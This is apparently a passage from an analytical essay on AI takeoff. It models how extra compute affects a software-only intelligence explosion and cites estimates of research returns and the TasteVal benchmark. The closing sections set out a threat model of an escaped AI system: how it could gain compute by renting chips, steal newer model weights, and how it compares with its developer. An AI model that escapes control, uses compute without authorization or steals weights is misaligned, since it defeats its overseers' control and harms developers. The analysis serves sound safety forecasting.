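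METR's summary gives no figure in H100e, but even a small share of a developer's fleet would be large compared with what an escaped system could acquire. In a fleet of 5 million H100e, 0.1% is 5,000, five times the middle estimate for what an escaped system could add in a month. The 5% that might be idle is 250,000. The developer could shut off all of this compute as soon as it noticed the unauthorized use.

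## Work out what the extra compute does to a software-only takeoff

In the middle estimate, a developer could give its improving system 2.4 times as much compute within a month. That would probably make the system's research 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends mainly on how much better AI software gets each time research effort doubles.

### How software could speed itself up

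The argument for a software-only takeoff starts with AI systems that can do AI research as well as a developer's staff. Each improvement they make to AI software gets more research out of the same chips, so the next one may come sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last.

Forethought's 2025 report on the subject uses a number, r, to describe which effect is stronger. r is how many times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the total makes software four times as good, so the same chips do research four times as fast. The next doubling of the total requires twice as much research but takes half as long. If r is 0.5, software gets only 1.4 times as good, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

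In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and copies never duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of software quality then takes

**2^(1/r − 1)**

times as long as the one before. That is 0.89 times as long if r is 1.2, and 1.19 times as long if r is 0.8. With r at 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first, which is why writers call the result an "explosion". Real software would reach some limit first. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, included such a limit in their simulations and gave about a 20% chance that more than ten years of AI progress would happen in one.

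### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while leading developers' staff grew about 2.4-fold. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Other estimates that Tadepalli lists range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) relies on estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent a takeoff, though it warns that the data are limited.

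Those higher figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Ho and Whitfill (2025), who think such claims rest on weak data and poorly specified models. One problem is that developers' chips multiplied along with their staff. If chips grew 3.3-fold a year and contributed as much to past progress as people did, research inputs grew about 2.8-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. This modest change in accounting lowers Tadepalli's estimate of r from 1.07 to 0.9, which moves it across the threshold.

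Tadepalli adds a second condition. The share of research tasks that AI can do must keep growing, or the tasks that only people can do will limit overall progress. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of a takeoff. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

### Add experiments to the model

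AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. A simple assumption is that research speed varies with the square root of experiment compute. Doubling that compute would then make research 1.4 times as fast, and a tenfold increase would make it 3.2 times as fast. The developer's 2.4-fold gain would make it 1.5 times as fast.

The square root is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true exponent. It applies only if the number of AI researchers stays the same, but a developer could use some of the new chips to run more of them. With 2.4 times as many researchers and 2.4 times as much experiment compute, research could be up to 2.4 times as fast, though duplicated work might reduce that to about 1.8 times.

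If research depends on experiments as well as AI labor, extra chips are more valuable, but a takeoff on a fixed stock of chips is harder. When AI labor and experiment compute each have an exponent of one half, better software raises only the labor term. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives a condition that, in this case, requires r to exceed 2 instead of 1. Even the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 are too low to meet it.

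The main reply is that better software can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of AI ability. If that holds for all the experiments that matter, both inputs grow with software and the threshold returns to 1.

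Skeptics answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, so they grow as the models do. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but research staff grew quickly over the same period, which may have hidden the effect of a weaker limit.

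### When labor and compute are poor substitutes

The square-root formula has no ceiling. With enough AI researchers, progress could be arbitrarily fast on today's chips. Economists often use a more general formula that allows for bottlenecks:

**speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

Labor and experiment compute both start at 1, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square-root version. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits the whole. Epoch AI has used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives these speeds:

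| AI labor | Compute unchanged | Compute doubled | Compute up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 times as much | 3.9 | 7.0 | 24 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 11 | 57 |

If labor stays the same, extra compute helps no more than before. A tenfold rise in compute makes research 2.4 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times under the square-root formula. But once labor has grown 100-fold, doubling compute makes research 1.8 times as fast, and a tenfold rise makes it 6.3 times as fast. With unlimited labor, research speed rises in proportion to compute.

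The amount of compute a developer can acquire therefore matters most if a lack of compute would block a software-only takeoff. It matters little if AI labor can easily replace experiments, because software would then soon matter far more than another few million chips.

The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. On a fixed stock of chips, unlimited labor can make research at most twice as fast if ρ is −1, 32 times as fast if it is −0.2, and about 1,000 times as fast if it is −0.1. Forethought reports that economists' estimates run from −1.2 to −0.15 and gives several reasons to expect a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research.

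The economic data cover a narrow range, in which the ratio of labor to capital often varies only about twofold, while a takeoff would change it by factors of thousands. The data also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. Their median answer was six times, already slightly above the ceiling of 5.7. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that −0.4 is too pessimistic.

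AI researchers also have options that a factory lacks. They can test an idea on a small model, stop a failing experiment early, or look for gains that need no large experiment. After weighing all this, Forethought still gave only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would bring a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year.

### What developers' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute and researchers can replace each other in AI research. They collected 27 company-years of data from between 2014 and 2024, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during that time. If the two are easy to swap, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee.

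Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about +0.6 in the general formula. An elasticity above 1 means that one input can replace the other well enough to avoid a hard bottleneck.

The answer reversed when they measured research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Each experiment needed more compute as models grew, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

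Neither result deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the second model, so the data contain no information about what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio is also doubtful because Denain and Wu found that much of what companies call training consists of experiments and unreleased models.

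Another weakness of the first model is its assumption that better software adds AI researchers but leaves the value of research compute unchanged. If software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, research labor and effective compute grow together, and progress can accelerate even when they are poor substitutes for each other. In the near-frontier model, the efficiency gain doesn't produce this acceleration, because it applies equally to the experiments and to the larger models they are meant to imitate. The disagreement is therefore about how well small experiments predict what works at large scale.

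### A one-time gain or a lasting change

Acquiring compute gives research effort a one-time boost. Growth would change lastingly only if the developer kept adding chips faster than before, or if software kept speeding up its own improvement. Neither of Tadepalli's two conditions for a takeoff includes the number of chips, so in that model doubling the chips makes research faster but can't turn a process that is slowing down into one that accelerates indefinitely.

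One way to express the size of a one-time gain is the time that normal expansion would take to provide it:

**months of normal growth = 12 × ln(multiple) ÷ ln(yearly growth)**

The world's compute has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a doubling takes about nine months and a tenfold rise about 29 months. The developer's 2.4-fold gain equals 11 months of growth at the world's rate, or about eight months at the developer's own rate if its fleet quadruples every year.

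The next table shows how this changes the time a takeoff needs for ten doublings of software quality, which make software about 1,000 times as good. We assume that the first doubling would take three months without extra compute and that research speed varies with the square root of compute. Here r is the return that remains after any bottleneck.

| r | No extra compute | Compute doubled | Compute up tenfold |
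|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 74 months | 52 months | 23 months |
| 1.2 | 19 months | 13 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 7 months | 3 months |

Extra compute shortens every takeoff by the same percentage but doesn't change the pattern within a row. With r at 0.8, each doubling still takes 19% longer than the last. The 22 months saved by doubling compute in that row are misleading, because the table is calculated with a fixed stock of chips. Over four or six years the developer would buy many more chips anyway, so the early gain would matter much less.

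With r at 2, most chips bought through normal purchases arrive too late to add much. A chip that arrives in month eight of a ten-month takeoff misses most of it, so nearly all the extra compute has to come from chips that are already running. Quickly diverting the developer's own fleet therefore matters most in the fastest takeoffs, even though it saves the fewest months there.

A developer also can't repeat the diversion. In the middle estimate, its system would have so much of the fleet after a month that taking the rest would not double its compute again.

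### Is the feedback already strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly calculate how strong the loop must be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their threshold is that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for model ability, makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude in 2026, whereas the earlier tools had shown no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a 12-fold gain over the same range. However, the effect of each point seems to be increasing, and *What if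 automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Even crossing that threshold might bring only a temporary spurt, because AI may be good at improving some parts of the software and poor at others. For example, if a program wastes half of a chip's speed, fixing that can double its output, but only once. After the easy improvements are made, the parts that AI is poor at improving limit the rate of progress.

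Developers have also started to move compute toward AI systems that do research, before any takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share may have started very small, but any such shift leaves less to gain from diverting compute later.

### Can better judgment replace compute?

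*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on experiments. It measures "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. An AI model or a human expert proposes the experiments, and a fixed coding agent writes the programs and runs them on a single H100 for up to 40 GPU-hours. Using the same coding agent throughout separates good judgment from fast coding.

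Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute, so it typically needed less than half the GPU-hours to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results differ so much between tasks. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

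The gain is time saved on the same hardware, which makes it more valuable than it may look. Under the square-root formula, a developer would need 5.3 times as much experiment compute to make research 2.3 times as fast. Even in the high estimate, the developer could acquire only 3.5 times as much in a month. The comparison is loose because a real laboratory runs many experiments at once and its experts already use AI.

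Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. If that pace continued and carried over to real research, then in less than four months better judgment would have the same effect as another 2.4-fold increase in compute.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would carry over fully. Models are reaching expert-level results much sooner, but the quality of their final results, ignoring how much compute they used, has improved more slowly, doubling only every 14.6 months throughout with no sign of acceleration.

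The tasks also have quick, clear scores, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models fell by about half, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 final submissions by AI models contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the human submissions, so the benchmark mostly tests skill at choosing and combining known methods.

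Another test is relevant to whether AI labor can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, which raised its total cost by 53% and its compute efficiency by an estimated 38%, though the interval around that estimate includes no gain. If the effect is real, a developer could get something like extra experiment compute from chips that are only good for running copies of a model.

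These results would change takeoff forecasts considerably. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, the share of simulations in which better research taste alone causes a takeoff rose from 51% to 88%. They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress would sustain itself over most of the plausible range if AI directed all the experiments. But if a third of research spending still went to people, progress would no longer sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

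### Does existing hardware make a takeoff abrupt?

People who expect an abrupt takeoff from a hardware overhang can point to the number of copies that existing chips could run. By the earlier estimate, one training cluster could run 300,000 to 3 million copies of a large current model. A developer that had just trained a model as good as its researchers could add hundreds of thousands of AI workers to its staff of a few thousand within days, without acquiring more chips.

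Even if these chips are busy, a developer can take them from other work, so the jump in labor can still happen. Research would speed up by less than labor grows, because experiment compute doesn't rise with the number of workers. A hundredfold increase in labor makes research ten times as fast under the square-root formula and 3.9 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. The change would also be less sudden if each new model took over a few more tasks, as has happened with coding, instead of one model taking over everything at once.

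The opposite view is that scarce compute will prevent a takeoff. Josephson (2025) supports this view in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* with the finding that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and test. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which new algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. On a fixed stock of chips, AI ability then stops rising at a level proportional to the square of the compute, so doubling the compute would raise that limit fourfold.

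In that case, the stock of compute affects how far a takeoff can go as well as how fast it starts. That case is deliberately extreme, though, and most progress may fall between it and Forethought's picture, in which experiments need less and less compute. TasteVal is some evidence against a strict limit, since AI models have learned to get more from the same chip. But its tasks all fit on one H100, so it can't show whether those methods would also work in a run on 100,000 chips.

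A third group would call acquirable compute secondary, because a software-only takeoff by definition needs no new hardware. That is right about the long run in any model where software can keep improving itself, because a 2.4-fold gain is slightly more than one doubling and a takeoff might involve ten or more. But the start may be what matters to everyone else. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes three months, doubling the compute cuts the first two doublings from about five months to three and a half. That leaves a month and a half less for the developer to test its systems or for a government to react.

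Most current estimates put r close to 1, so small differences in any input could decide whether progress speeds up or slows down for a year or two. Ordinary growth in the chip supply is large enough to have that effect, but a single month's acquisitions would mostly make the same events happen sooner.

### Could an escaped system keep pace?

After a month, an escaped system would have about 1,100 H100e by the middle estimate. The developer's system would have about 3 million, or about 2,800 times as much. If the two had equal amounts of AI labor, the square-root formula would make the developer's research about 50 times as fast. But the developer would also have more labor, because running copies of the AI takes chips too. With both inputs 2,800 times as large, its research could be up to 2,800 times as fast, depending on how much the copies duplicated each other's work.

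The escaped system could still do some research. Half of its chips could run between a few hundred and a few thousand copies of itself, while the other half ran 550 experiments of the size used in TasteVal at the same time. It might well find ways to run its own model with less compute. But it couldn't train a leading model, because a training run that occupies 650,000 H100e for eight months, as in the earlier example, would take nearly 400 years on 1,100 H100e. Even on 17,000 H100e, the high estimate, the run would take about 25 years.

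Better software could in principle make up for the missing hardware, but the system would need software about 2,800 times as efficient as the developer's. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that AI algorithms become three to ten times as efficient each year. At those rates, the escaped system would have to be 3.5 to 7 years ahead. It would start with no lead, since it is a copy of a system the developer already has. If r is above 1, the faster researcher's lead also keeps growing.

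The system's compute does grow faster than the developer's in percentage terms, 11-fold in the first month compared with 2.4-fold, but only because the system starts with so little. A steady income can't sustain that growth, because it pays for the same few hundred chips however long the system waits. If the system could repeat its first month's growth, it would overtake the developer in less than four months. Renting 3 million H100e at $3 an hour would cost about $6.5 billion a month, roughly twice what Anthropic was spending on all its compute in the third quarter of 2026.

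The escaped system could avoid much of this research by copying other people's. Developers publish some of their methods, and stealing a newer model's weights could give the system years of progress. That would narrow its software gap with the leading developers, but not its hardware gap. This might be enough for a system trying to survive, earn money or cause damage, since none of these requires keeping up with those developers.

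If every developer stopped AI research for a year, an escaped system running on 1,100 H100e would make only as much progress in that year as a developer could have made in a few hours to a week. The larger risk is that a pause would leave developers' chips underused. Developers might then rent some of them out, and an escaped system could rent as many of those as it had money for.
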